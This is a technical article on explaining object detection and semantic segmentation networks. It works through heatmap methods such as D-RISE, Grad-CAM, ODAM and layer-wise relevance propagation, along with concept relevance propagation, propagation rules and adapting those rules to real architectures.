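# Explaining object detection and segmentation networks with relevance propagation, concepts and prototypes

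## What detectors and segmentation networks output, and why a heatmap says little about them

Object detection and semantic segmentation are computer vision tasks in which a neural network locates and names things in an image. An object detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each thing it finds and gives the box a score for every class it was trained to recognize. A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel. Driver assistance, medical screening and drone surveys of floods all use one or the other. Both kinds of network learn from labelled images, but the labels don't specify which features to use, so a detector could draw a correct box around a horse based on the horse's head, the saddle or the fence behind it.

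Explainable AI tries to find out which. Much of its work on images concerns classifiers and usually produces a heatmap, a picture of the input in which colour marks how much each pixel mattered to the prediction. A heatmap is informative for a classifier because it adds a location to the label, but detectors and segmentation networks already output locations.

### What comes out of the network

A convolutional filter is a small grid of learned weights. The network slides it across the image, multiplying the weights by the pixel values at each position and adding up the results. These sums form a new grid, called a channel or feature map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. A layer has many filters, and each filter in the next layer takes all the earlier channels as input, so later layers can combine edges and colours into patterns such as fur or wheels. The grids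 usually shrink from layer to layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report 14 × 14 cells for the last convolutional layers of the classifiers VGG and AlexNet. They expect these late layers to offer the best compromise between representing what the image shows and where it appears.

Many detectors arrange such layers in three parts. The backbone extracts features from the image. The neck merges channels from several depths of the backbone, because a distant car may show up only in a fine grid, while a nearby bus fits better in a coarse one. The prediction head turns the merged features into boxes and class scores. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) used a detector with these three parts, YOLOv6s6, to find cars in drone images of a flood. It has 136 layers and 41 million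 parameters. YOLOv6s6 is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and correct its outline. In *Explaining What Machines See*, a review of explanation methods for detectors, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) write that two-stage detectors are typically more accurate but slower, and warn that some explanation methods work for only one of the two types.

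For each candidate box, the head outputs four coordinates and one score per class. With the 80 classes of MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, that makes 84 numbers per box. Some detectors add an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object. Because there are far too many candidates and they overlap, detectors such as Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 drop the boxes with low scores and then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the best-scoring box in each group of overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. The user sees only the boxes that remain, so an object can be missing because the network never recognised it or because the filtering removed a reasonable candidate.

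A segmentation network has an encoder that shrinks the image to compact features and a decoder that expands them to about the size of the image. It outputs one logit (a raw score) per class at every pixel, and each pixel gets the class with the highest logit. For a 500 × 400 pixel image and 21 classes, the network outputs 4.2 million logits.

These formats matter because the usual methods explain one number at a time. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the predicted class. A detector outputs a class score for each of many boxes, plus coordinates that also need explaining, and a segmentation network outputs a score for every pixel of the object. The user of the method therefore has to decide which of these numbers to explain and how to add them up.

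### Where, what, and how usually

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. For three people, the heatmaps all highlighted the region around the eyes, but the features behind the predictions differed. Large irises and round eyes led to the age group 3–7, a more visible white of the eye to 25–32, and heavy wrinkles to over 60. A heatmap shows where the evidence lies, but not what the network recognised there.

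An explanation of a single prediction does not show whether the network usually decides that way. For example, a flamingo prediction may rest on feathers, red colour and water, but a person who knows this about one photograph still cannot tell whether that mix is normal for the model. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method based on comparing individual decisions with typical ones.

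Researchers call an explanation local if it accounts for a single prediction and global if it describes the model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a category, semi-local, for explanations of one class. Heatmaps are local. Pictures of what each channel generally responds to are global. They show everything the network has learned to detect, but they don't show which of those features contributed to a particular prediction. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), developed by Achtibat and colleagues, combines the two kinds of explanation. It gives each channel its own heatmap for a single prediction, together with example images that show what the channel represents.

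The channels with the highest values don't reliably show which features a network used for a particular prediction. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* with a photograph of a horse and rider at a hurdle. If an analyst wants to know why the network segmented the horse, the most active channels may not help, because they may respond to the rider or to no object of interest at all. Activation shows only that a feature is present, so the analyst needs its relevance, which is the share of the horse score that the feature accounts for.

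A channel can be highly active and still contribute little to the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horse score is a weighted sum of two channels. A riding-hat channel has activation 8 and weight 0.1, so it contributes 0.8. A mane channel has activation 3 and weight 2, so it contributes 6. In a real network, many layers lie between a channel and the output, which makes the contribution harder to estimate, but the same distinction applies. It matters most in crowded scenes, which detectors are designed to handle. In a picture of several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin is active on all of them, so its activation map cannot explain the box around one. Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested the distinction in four networks. In all four, switching off the most relevant channels changed the output more than switching off the most active ones.

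### The heatmap of a bus

When a segmentation network marks a bus in a street scene, the heatmap for that prediction looks much like the bus mask, as Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show, so it adds little to what the mask already shows. This is probably because the heatmap sums the explanations for every pixel in the mask. Each pixel has its own bus score, and the image region that supports that score tends to lie close by, so the sum covers the bus. Heatmaps for detections have a milder form of the same problem and tend to fill the box.

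Heatmaps can still be useful for such networks. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives counterexamples to the objection that a detector's boxes already mark everything important to it. Heatmaps for skis highlighted the ski poles. Inside the box, a cat's face mattered more than its body, and a laptop detection relied on the Apple logo. The average heatmap of all detected sinks in MS COCO showed high importance in the area above the box, where the tap usually is. The dataset's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink.

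A heatmap is informative when the evidence sits outside the object or in a small part of it, and close to redundant when the network uses the object as a whole. Even when it is informative, it marks a region without identifying which feature there the network used. A bright patch on the hurdle in front of the horse could come from the hurdle's colour, its shape or the grass around it. In that example, a breakdown by channel identified the feature, because the channel in question responded to vertical bars.

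### Three ways to compute importance

Heydari and colleagues sort attribution methods, the methods that hand out importance scores, into perturbation, gradient and decomposition.

Perturbation methods change the image and watch the output. D-RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, does this for detectors. It draws a coarse 16 × 16 grid, switches each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and blacks out the parts that are off. It repeats this 5,000 times and runs the detector on every masked image. The boxes shift from one masked image to the next, so for each image the method looks for the candidate most similar to the detection it has to explain. Similarity is the product

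$$s = \mathrm{IoU} \times \cos(P_t, P_j) \times O_j$$

where IoU is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, the cosine compares their lists of class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the candidate's objectness. Since the three factors multiply, a low value in any of them makes the match poor. The heatmap is the sum of all masks, each weighted by its best match, so pixels that were visible whenever the detection survived come out bright. All this requires only the ability to submit images and receive detections, which makes it suitable for a proprietary model behind an interface. It can even explain an object that the detector missed, since the target box need not come from the model: for an undetected backpack, the heatmap still picked out the straps. The price is time, about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on a Tesla V100 graphics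 processor.

Gradient methods ask how the score would respond to a tiny change in the input or in a channel. Grad-CAM is the standard example. It takes the score $y^c$ of class $c$, computes the gradient with respect to every cell of every channel $A^k$ in a late layer, and averages over the $Z$ cells of the channel to get one weight per channel. Then it adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

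$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its heatmap is only as fine as the channels, which have 14 × 14 cells in the classifiers above. Petsiuk and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method, found that on YOLOv3 it highlighted all objects of similar classes instead of the one in the chosen box, because a single feature map serves several detections at once. More generally, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, their review of Grad-CAM and related methods, that a gradient measures local sensitivity, which need not equal contribution, and that it can vanish or become noisy. Gradient methods are model-agnostic, as Heydari and colleagues call them,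 only in the sense that they work with any differentiable architecture. The analyst still needs the weights, which D-RISE does not require.

Decomposition methods divide the score itself. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced for image classifiers, the output score passes back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit hands its portion on to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer:

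$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_d R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

The last sum runs over the pixels and gives the heatmap. The earlier sums give the relevance of every intermediate unit, which explanations by channel are built from. An efficient implementation takes about as much computation as a gradient, so it needs seconds per image where perturbation can take minutes. However, LRP needs full access to the network, and someone has to work out a suitable rule for each new type of layer.

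### What people use the explanations for

The best-known use of heatmaps is finding shortcuts, features that go along with a class in the training images without being part of it. Researchers also speak of the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, grouped a classifier's heatmaps and discovered that it relied on a watermark in the images of one dataset. Petsiuk and colleagues tried the same grouping on detectors trained with MS COCO and found no such shortcut, so they planted one. They put a blue dot at the top left corner of every box around a fire hydrant and trained YOLOv3 on the result. When they later moved the dot onto empty background, the detector could report a hydrant there, and the D-RISE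 heatmap highlighted the dot. Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found a natural shortcut in YOLOv6, whose frisbee detections used channels for dogs. When they painted the dog out of a picture, the frisbee detection disappeared.

Explanations also help to check data. Dreyer and colleagues (2023) sorted image classifiers' predictions by the features behind them and found ImageNet tigers labeled "tiger cat" and buses labeled "passenger car". In the flood images of Heydari and colleagues, the same procedure separated out a group of blurry cars, which made up 11% of the training examples.

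The most ambitious use is to warn of a possible error at the moment of prediction. The flood detector once mistook a roof window for a white car. The detector's channel for the side windows of white vehicles had contributed far more than in a typical car detection, and PCX flagged the prediction as an outlier. Heydari and colleagues give only this one example and don't report how many errors PCX catches this way or how many correct detections it flags by mistake.

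To get results of this kind, an analyst first chooses the output to explain, then propagates relevance back from it using rules that suit the network's layers. The analyst then splits the relevance by channel and works out what the important channels respond to. After explaining many predictions this way, the analyst can summarise the typical ones as prototypes and look for outliers. Other methods obtain concepts and prototypes differently, and some build them into the network from the start. Finally, the analyst examines the model's behaviour, above all how much it relies on the background, and tests whether the heatmaps, channel scores and prototypes match what the network computes.

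## Choosing the output to explain and passing relevance back from it

To start an LRP explanation, the analyst creates an array with the same shape as the network's output, enters a starting relevance for the numbers to be explained and sets the rest to zero. LRP then passes this relevance back to the pixels. Different starting arrays give different heatmaps for the same network and image, so an analyst can't tell what a heatmap explains without knowing what was in the starting array.

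### One box, or a set of pixels

For a classifier, relevance propagation usually starts from the logit of one class. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) specifies the value before the softmax. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all classes, so each probability depends on every class. A logit is typically one weighted sum of the features in the layer below, which makes it easier to divide among them.

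L-CRP, the version of CRP that Dreyer and colleagues (2022) built for detectors and segmentation networks, treats a detected box in the same way. To explain why box $k$ received class $y$, L-CRP starts from

$$R^{L}_{(b,c)} = \delta_{bk}\,\delta_{cy}\,f_c(x)$$

$\delta$ is 1 if its two indices match and 0 otherwise, so the only non-zero entry is the logit of class $y$ for the chosen box. Each box needs its own backward pass and gets its own heatmap. The analyst still has to find the output units that a displayed box came from. *Explaining YOLO* (Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2022) does this by running non-maximum suppression in reverse.

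A segmentation network has no single logit for an object. In principle the analyst could explain every output pixel separately and add up the results:

$$R_i = \sum_j w_j\, R_{i,j}$$

where $R_{i,j}$ is the relevance of input pixel $i$ for output pixel $j$, and $w_j$ is a weight that the analyst chooses. In practice one backward pass is enough. Once the forward pass has fixed the activations, LRP splits relevance in fixed proportions, so propagating the weighted sum gives the same heatmap as summing thousands of separate ones. L-CRP starts with a one at each pixel where class $y$ has the highest logit, and a zero everywhere else.

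Suppose a mask has three pixels with bus logits of 8, 2 and 1, the first in the middle of the bus and the other two on its outline. If each pixel starts with its logit as its relevance, the total is 11, and the middle pixel supplies 73% of it, against 18% and 9% for the others. The heatmap then mostly explains the middle of the bus, where the evidence is strongest. If each pixel starts with a relevance of one, the two uncertain outline pixels together contribute twice as much as the confident one. This suits an analyst who wants to know why the mask has the shape it has.

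Dreyer and colleagues weight every pixel in a mask equally, so the total relevance equals the number of pixels. A bus that covers 20,000 pixels starts with 20,000 units of relevance, while a distant car might start with 500. To compare two masks, the analyst first has to divide each mask's relevance values by that mask's total.

The weights can also pick out a region. Dreyer and colleagues explain a bus prediction twice, first with weights of one over the whole mask and then with weights of one only on the wheels. The second heatmap shows what in the image supports the bus score at the wheels. If much of its relevance fell on the bodywork, that would suggest the network labels wheels partly by what they are attached to.

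### Box coordinates and objectness

Explaining a box's class logit doesn't show why the box ends where it does. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out that a detection needs one explanation for what was found and another for where the box was placed, and that most black-box methods were designed for classification rather than detection.

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, explain each number separately. Their method modifies Grad-CAM, whose single weight per channel can't tell one person in a crowd from the next. ODAM keeps a weight for every cell of every channel:

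$$H^{(p)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y^{(p)}}{\partial A^k}\Big) \circ A^k\Big)$$

$Y^{(p)}$ is any differentiable number belonging to prediction $p$, such as its class score or its left edge. $A^k$ is a channel, $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell, and $\Phi$ is a Gaussian blur that smooths the noisy gradients and whose width depends on the object's size. One detection yields five heatmaps, one for the class score and one for each of the four coordinates.

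In FCOS, one of the detectors that Zhao and Chan tested, the box coordinates are relative to an anchor point, and larger values mean a larger box. A bright patch on the heatmap for an edge therefore marks features that push the edge outwards. ReLU removes whatever pulls it inwards, so the heatmap helps explain why the box isn't smaller, but not why it isn't larger. Each heatmap takes about 2 milliseconds, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes roughly 3 minutes per image on the same detector.

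Even these heatmaps can spill onto neighbouring objects in crowded scenes. Zhao and Chan add a training objective that rewards similar heatmaps for boxes on the same object and different heatmaps for boxes on different objects. This separates the heatmaps better, but they now describe a retrained detector, so they don't help explain one already in use. The separated heatmaps can also guide non-maximum suppression. If two boxes overlap heavily but have very different heatmaps, they probably show two people, one partly hidden by the other, so the filter keeps both. It drops one of two boxes that overlap little but have nearly identical heatmaps, because they probably show the same person.

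In detectors that score objectness, the score helps determine whether a candidate box is kept. Kirchknopf and colleagues applied Grad-CAM separately to objectness and class probability in Tiny YOLOv3, a small detector that they had trained to find people, cycles, cars, trucks and trains from a vehicle's cameras. For one correctly detected person, the class heatmap was bright mostly on people, including the one in the box, while the objectness heatmap was bright wherever the network detected a potential object. Neither heatmap was specific to the box, which agrees with Petsiuk and colleagues' earlier finding for Grad-CAM on YOLOv3. But the two heatmaps differ enough that explaining the class score doesn't also explain objectness. This matters most when the detector misses an object, because objectness may have been too low even though the class evidence was sufficient.

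The same experiments showed that scaling heatmaps individually can hide how confident the detector was. Software usually stretches each heatmap from its own minimum to its own maximum, so a weak explanation looks as vivid as a strong one. In one street image, the detector mistook a red poster with a white block of text for a truck. Both heatmaps looked strong when scaled individually, but faded when Kirchknopf and colleagues scaled them jointly with the explanations for the whole dataset, because the detector's confidence was low. LRP keeps this information if it starts from the logit, as L-CRP does for boxes, and loses it if every explanation starts from a value of one.

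### Competing classes

The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A feature that raises the dog, cat and sheep logits equally therefore doesn't favour dog over cat or sheep, but an explanation of the dog logit alone will still highlight that feature.

In *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector*, Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues (2019) computed LRP heatmaps for a dog detected by SSD, a one-stage detector. The heatmap for "dog" was almost indistinguishable from one for the hypothetical class "cat". Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had reported the same weakness in image classifiers and proposed their own contrastive remedy in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*.

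Contrastive relevance propagation starts with a one at the target class $k^*$ and passes it back a single step, to the features just below the classification layer, counting only positive contributions. It does the same for the other classes and subtracts their average:

$$R_i = R_i[k^*] - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq k^*} R_i[k]$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Only this difference travels on to the pixels. With invented numbers for three features:

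| Feature | Relevance for dog | Average for other classes | Contrastive relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Snout | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Woolly texture | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Plain LRP would rank fur first. The contrastive version drops fur, because it supports the rivals just as much, and ranks the snout first. The last column adds up to zero because every class started with the same total of one, so contrastive relevance is no longer a share of the dog score. A negative value marks a feature that supports the average rival more than the target. Tsunakawa and colleagues also see values spread almost symmetrically around zero.

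They compared the method's heatmaps for "dog" and "sheep" within the same box, where SSD had labelled a dog as a sheep. They also examined a box that SSD had wrongly shifted and stretched to the left and upwards, using one heatmap for each of the four location outputs.

Box coordinates need care because LRP divides a number relative to zero. If a box edge lies 310 pixels from the left border of the image, dividing up the 310 makes little sense, since the number grows when the object moves right even though the evidence for the edge stays the same. SSD avoids this problem by predicting offsets from a set of default boxes. An offset of zero leaves the default box unchanged, so features can account for a positive offset. The method follows the contributions with the same sign as the offset. It then subtracts the average relevance over the classes, so the remaining relevance reflects the object's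 position more than its identity.

Tsunakawa and colleagues abbreviate their method to CRP, which is also the abbreviation for concept relevance propagation, a later and different method. They demonstrated theirs on SSD and left YOLO for future work. *Heatmap-based explanation of YOLOv5 object detection with layer-wise relevance propagation* (Karasmanoglou, Antonakakis and Zervakis, 2022) adapts LRP to YOLOv5 and produces heatmaps of relevance to the output class, localised within an estimate of the box. The accompanying code, *yolo-heatmaps*, now works with YOLOv8 and has an option for a contrastive version. Its example calls specify a class such as "person" but not a box, so if several people are in the picture, the explanation is broader than L-CRP's. *DetDSHAP* (2025) explains individual YOLOv5 boxes, but it builds on DeepSHAP, a different method of assigning contribution scores to a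 network's inputs.

L-CRP starts from one logit and makes no such comparison between classes. Dreyer and colleagues produce most of their heatmaps with the positive-only rule that gave near-identical pictures for dog and cat in SSD. Whether YOLOv5 or YOLOv6 behaves like SSD in this respect is an open question, but an analyst can easily check any given case by explaining the same box again for the runner-up class.

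### Dividing up one neuron's relevance

Once the output to explain has been chosen, the next step is to pass its relevance back through the network. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as a generalisation of the obvious way to explain a linear model. A linear model computes $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, so input $i$ contributes exactly $w_i x_i$, and these contributions plus the bias $b$ add up to the output. A deep network as a whole isn't linear, but each neuron begins with a weighted sum of this kind.

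Let $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ be the contribution of unit $i$, with activation $a_i$, to neuron $j$ in the layer above. Leaving out the bias for now, the neuron's sum is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$. Suppose neuron $j$ has already received relevance $R_j$. LRP makes two demands on the amount $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ that goes to unit $i$. It should be proportional to the contribution, so $R_{i \leftarrow j} = c\,z_{ij}$ for some constant $c$. And the amounts should add up to $R_j$, so that nothing gets lost. Adding up gives $c\,z_j = R_j$, hence $c = R_j / z_j$ and

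$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The second formula is needed because a unit usually feeds many neurons and receives relevance from all of them. If it receives 3 from one and −1 from another, its relevance is 2. Each neuron passes back exactly as much relevance as it has, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

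The same logic applies to other operations, such as max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small patch. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) gives all the relevance to the unit that held that value. A unit with zero activation contributes nothing, so the formula above gives it no relevance.

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) interprets positive relevance as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

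### Four rules

The basic formula divides by $z_j$, so it becomes unstable when $z_j$ is close to zero. Dreyer and colleagues use four variants, in which $z^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise.

| Rule | Amount passed from neuron $j$ to unit $i$ | Contributions 3, 2, −1; relevance 4 | Contributions 10, −9; relevance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$ | 3, 2, −1 | 10, −9 |
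| Gamma (at 0.25) | $\dfrac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_i z_{ij}^+}\,R_j$ | 2.86, 1.90, −0.76 | 3.57, −2.57 |
| z+ | $\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_i z_{ij}^+}\,R_j$ | 2.4, 1.6, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Flat | $\dfrac{1}{\sum_i 1}\,R_j$ | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the first example, the contributions sum to 4, which is also the neuron's relevance, so with $\varepsilon$ near zero each unit receives relevance equal to its contribution. The z+ rule ignores the −1 and splits the 4 in the ratio 3 to 2. The gamma rule raises the positive contributions by a quarter, to 3.75 and 2.5, and leaves the −1 unchanged. The new sum is 5.25, and multiplying each value by 4/5.25 gives the figures in the table.

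In the second example, the contributions nearly cancel. Under the epsilon rule, a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes back 10 and −9, which still sum to 1 but are much larger in magnitude. If the unit that received 10 has inputs in the same ratio, it passes back 100 and −90, and the same ratio one layer further down gives 1,000. Near-cancellation is common in deep networks, and Dreyer and colleagues say this is why the epsilon rule produces noisy heatmaps for them.

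A larger $\varepsilon$ dampens the effect. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the same neuron passes back 5 and −4.5. These add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance has disappeared. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the term's purpose as absorbing relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. But zennit, the software that Dreyer and colleagues use, sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ by default, which does little more than prevent division by zero.

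The gamma rule limits the growth in scores without losing any relevance. Its extra term in the denominator works like an $\varepsilon$ that scales with the size of the positive contributions. At $\gamma = 0.25$, the positive scores from a neuron with a positive sum add up to at most five times its relevance, however nearly its positive and negative contributions cancel, since $(1+\gamma)/\gamma = 5$. As $\gamma$ grows, the rule approaches z+ and this factor falls to one.

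The $\gamma$ rule can fail when a neuron's contributions sum to a negative number. For example, contributions of 4 and −5 with $\gamma = 0.25$ give a denominator of $-1 + 0.25 \times 4 = 0$. Dreyer and colleagues use a generalised version, which boosts the positive contributions if the sum is positive and the negative ones if it is negative. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a form that also handles negative activations, which the simple rule isn't designed for.

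The flat rule disregards both weights and activations. Dreyer and colleagues apply it only to the first convolutional layer, where a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 inputs and each gets 1/27 of the relevance. They use it there because the proportional rules depend on how software shifts and rescales pixel values before they enter the network. Under those rules, a pixel whose value ends up at exactly zero gets no relevance, and a different rescaling would have put the zero at another shade. The flat rule removes this dependence but slightly blurs the heatmap.

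An older family, the alpha-beta rule, treats positive and negative contributions as two separate pots. As *EVO-LRP* (2025) writes it,

$$R_j = \sum_k \Big(\alpha\,\frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+} - \beta\,\frac{a_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^-}\Big) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0$$

where $j$ is now the lower unit and $k$ the upper one. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ this is the z+ rule for non-negative activations, and it is the setting that Tsunakawa and colleagues start from. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the first example comes out as 4.8, 3.2 and −4. The small contribution of −1 receives a score of −4 because it is alone in the negative pot.

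To get readable heatmaps, Dreyer and colleagues apply z+ to all convolutional layers after the first, except in YOLOv6, where they find the gamma rule stable enough. Explanations of classifiers often use different rules at different depths, with epsilon near the output and more stabilising rules closer to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Montavon and colleagues with this strategy and describes the combined heatmaps as more faithful in practice than those from any single rule. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* objects that the user must tune and mix rules for each dataset. The objection seems fair, since the derivation above doesn't determine $\gamma$, and no single rule was best throughout Dreyer and colleagues' tests.

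### What conservation guarantees

If the total relevance stays constant across layers, an analyst can say that a region received 30% of it and know what the 30% refers to. Comparing the total between layers also checks the software, because a change suggests that the implementation handles an operation wrongly or that some term has absorbed relevance.

Not every LRP rule conserves relevance exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that LRP conserves relevance by construction, but *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) checks each rule and finds that the gamma rule preserves total relevance while the epsilon rule does not. The loss is usually negligible when $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

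Bias terms can take a larger share of the relevance. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) includes the bias in $z_j$ in its version of the epsilon rule. Adding a bias of 1 to the first example raises the sum to 5. The three units then receive 2.4, 1.6 and −0.8, a total of 3.2. The remaining 0.8 stays with the bias and does not reach the pixels.

Even exact conservation doesn't show that the relevance was split correctly. The flat rule conserves relevance exactly, and would do so on a network with random weights. It also gives relevance to inputs whose weight is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns more generally that some rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output.

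A relevance of 3 also doesn't mean that the score would fall by 3 without that feature. If the earlier neuron with contributions 10 and −9 is followed by a ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, the output is 1. Without the first input, the sum would be −9 and the output 0, a drop of 1. The z+ rule gives that input a relevance of 1, which matches the drop, while epsilon gives it 10. Without the second input, the output would rise from 1 to 10. Epsilon's relevance of −9 matches that change, while z+ gives the input 0. Both rules conserve the total relevance, but neither correctly measures the effect of removing each input. A z+ heatmap is less noisy partly because it leaves out the evidence against the class.

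The choice of rule can reverse the colours of a heatmap. Many detectors convert each class logit into a probability separately, without a softmax, so a probability below 0.5 corresponds to a negative logit. For example, a box with a probability of 0.4 has a logit of about −0.4. If the analyst starts from that logit and uses z+ throughout, every supporting feature receives negative relevance and looks like evidence against the object. The epsilon rule avoids this at the output layer because the negative sum in its denominator cancels the negative starting value. Starting from one instead gives the correct signs under z+ but flips them under epsilon.

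The heatmap also depends on how the network's layers are arranged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that LRP is guaranteed to give the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function only if it uses the standard rules and the networks belong to particular families of architectures. For instance, merging two neighbouring layers into one can change the heatmap even when the predictions stay the same.

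## Fitting the propagation rules to real architectures

LRP's basic formula divides relevance among the terms of a weighted sum. Detectors and segmentation networks also normalise, add, enlarge and multiply feature maps, and each of these operations needs its own rule. LRP software such as zennit works by modifying the gradient calculation, so when a rule is missing, the ordinary gradient usually passes through without an error message and the result still looks like a heatmap.

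An addition, for example, can double the total relevance if it has no propagation rule. If $y = a + b$, the gradient of $y$ is 1 with respect to both terms, so a relevance of 5 at $y$ becomes 5 at $a$ and another 5 at $b$. ResNet-50, a common backbone, has 16 blocks that end in such an addition. If the total doubles at each one, it has grown 65,536-fold at the input of the first block. Comparing the totals between layers reveals this growth, and would also reveal a loss of relevance.

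Other mistakes leave a grid in the heatmap. When a 3 × 3 filter moves two pixels at a time, some pixels fall under one filter position, some under two and some under four. A rule that gives every covered pixel an equal share, like the flat rule, turns a uniform area into a checkerboard with brightness in the ratio 1:2:4. The total is still correct, so a conservation check won't reveal the error. A grid can also be correct, because a 1 × 1 filter that moves two cells at a time reads only one cell in four, and the other three contribute nothing along that path. Noise is the hardest symptom to interpret, because near-cancellation can cause it even when every layer has a suitable rule.

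### Merging BatchNorm

One remedy is to change the network before explaining it. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) defines canonization as replacing a model $f$ with a model $g$ that computes the same function but lacks the components that cause trouble. The usual target is BatchNorm, a layer that stabilises training. In a finished network it subtracts a stored mean $\mu$ from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale $s$ and adds a learned shift $t$. If the layer before it computes $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, then

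$$s\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + t = \sum_i \frac{s\,w_i}{\sigma}\,x_i + \Big(\frac{s\,(b - \mu)}{\sigma} + t\Big)$$

The right-hand side is another weighted sum with a bias, so one convolution can replace the pair.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler option, which is to pass relevance through BatchNorm unchanged. Under the z+ rule, this gives the same result as merging if $s$ is positive, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change their proportions. If $s$ is negative, inputs that raise the convolution's sum lower the channel's value after BatchNorm, so this option credits the wrong inputs.

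Merging BatchNorm into a convolution moves the stored mean into the bias. A large negative bias can nearly cancel the inputs' contributions, and an epsilon rule that includes the bias in its denominator then inflates the inputs' relevance. Some architectures also put a ReLU between BatchNorm and the next convolution, in which case merging the two requires handling the ReLU first.

Dreyer and colleagues merge BatchNorm into the preceding layer in all their networks, citing earlier evidence that this improves explanations significantly. Engineers also do this for speed. For example, Xu, Xiong and Bhattacharyya (2022) merge BatchNorm into the convolutions before timing their segmentation network, *PIDNet*. The merged network may therefore be closer to the deployed one than the original is.

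### The four networks of the L-CRP study

Dreyer and colleagues applied L-CRP to two segmentation networks and two detectors:

| Network | Task | Data | What needs attention besides BatchNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet with a VGG-13 encoder | Segmentation | Cityscapes, street scenes photographed from a car | Copies of encoder channels in the decoder |
| DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone | Segmentation | Pascal VOC 2012, everyday objects | Additions at skip connections |
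| YOLOv5m | Detection | MS COCO 2017 | Additions at skip connections |
| YOLOv6s | Detection | MS COCO 2017 | Parallel branches in RepVGG blocks |

The UNet is a weak model. Dreyer and colleagues trained it on images reduced to 512 × 256 pixels, and its average intersection over union (IoU) with the true masks was 35.1% across the classes. The smallest PIDNet scores 78.8% on the Cityscapes validation images at their full 2048 × 1024 pixels. We may therefore learn little about how a good street-scene network works from explanations of this UNet.

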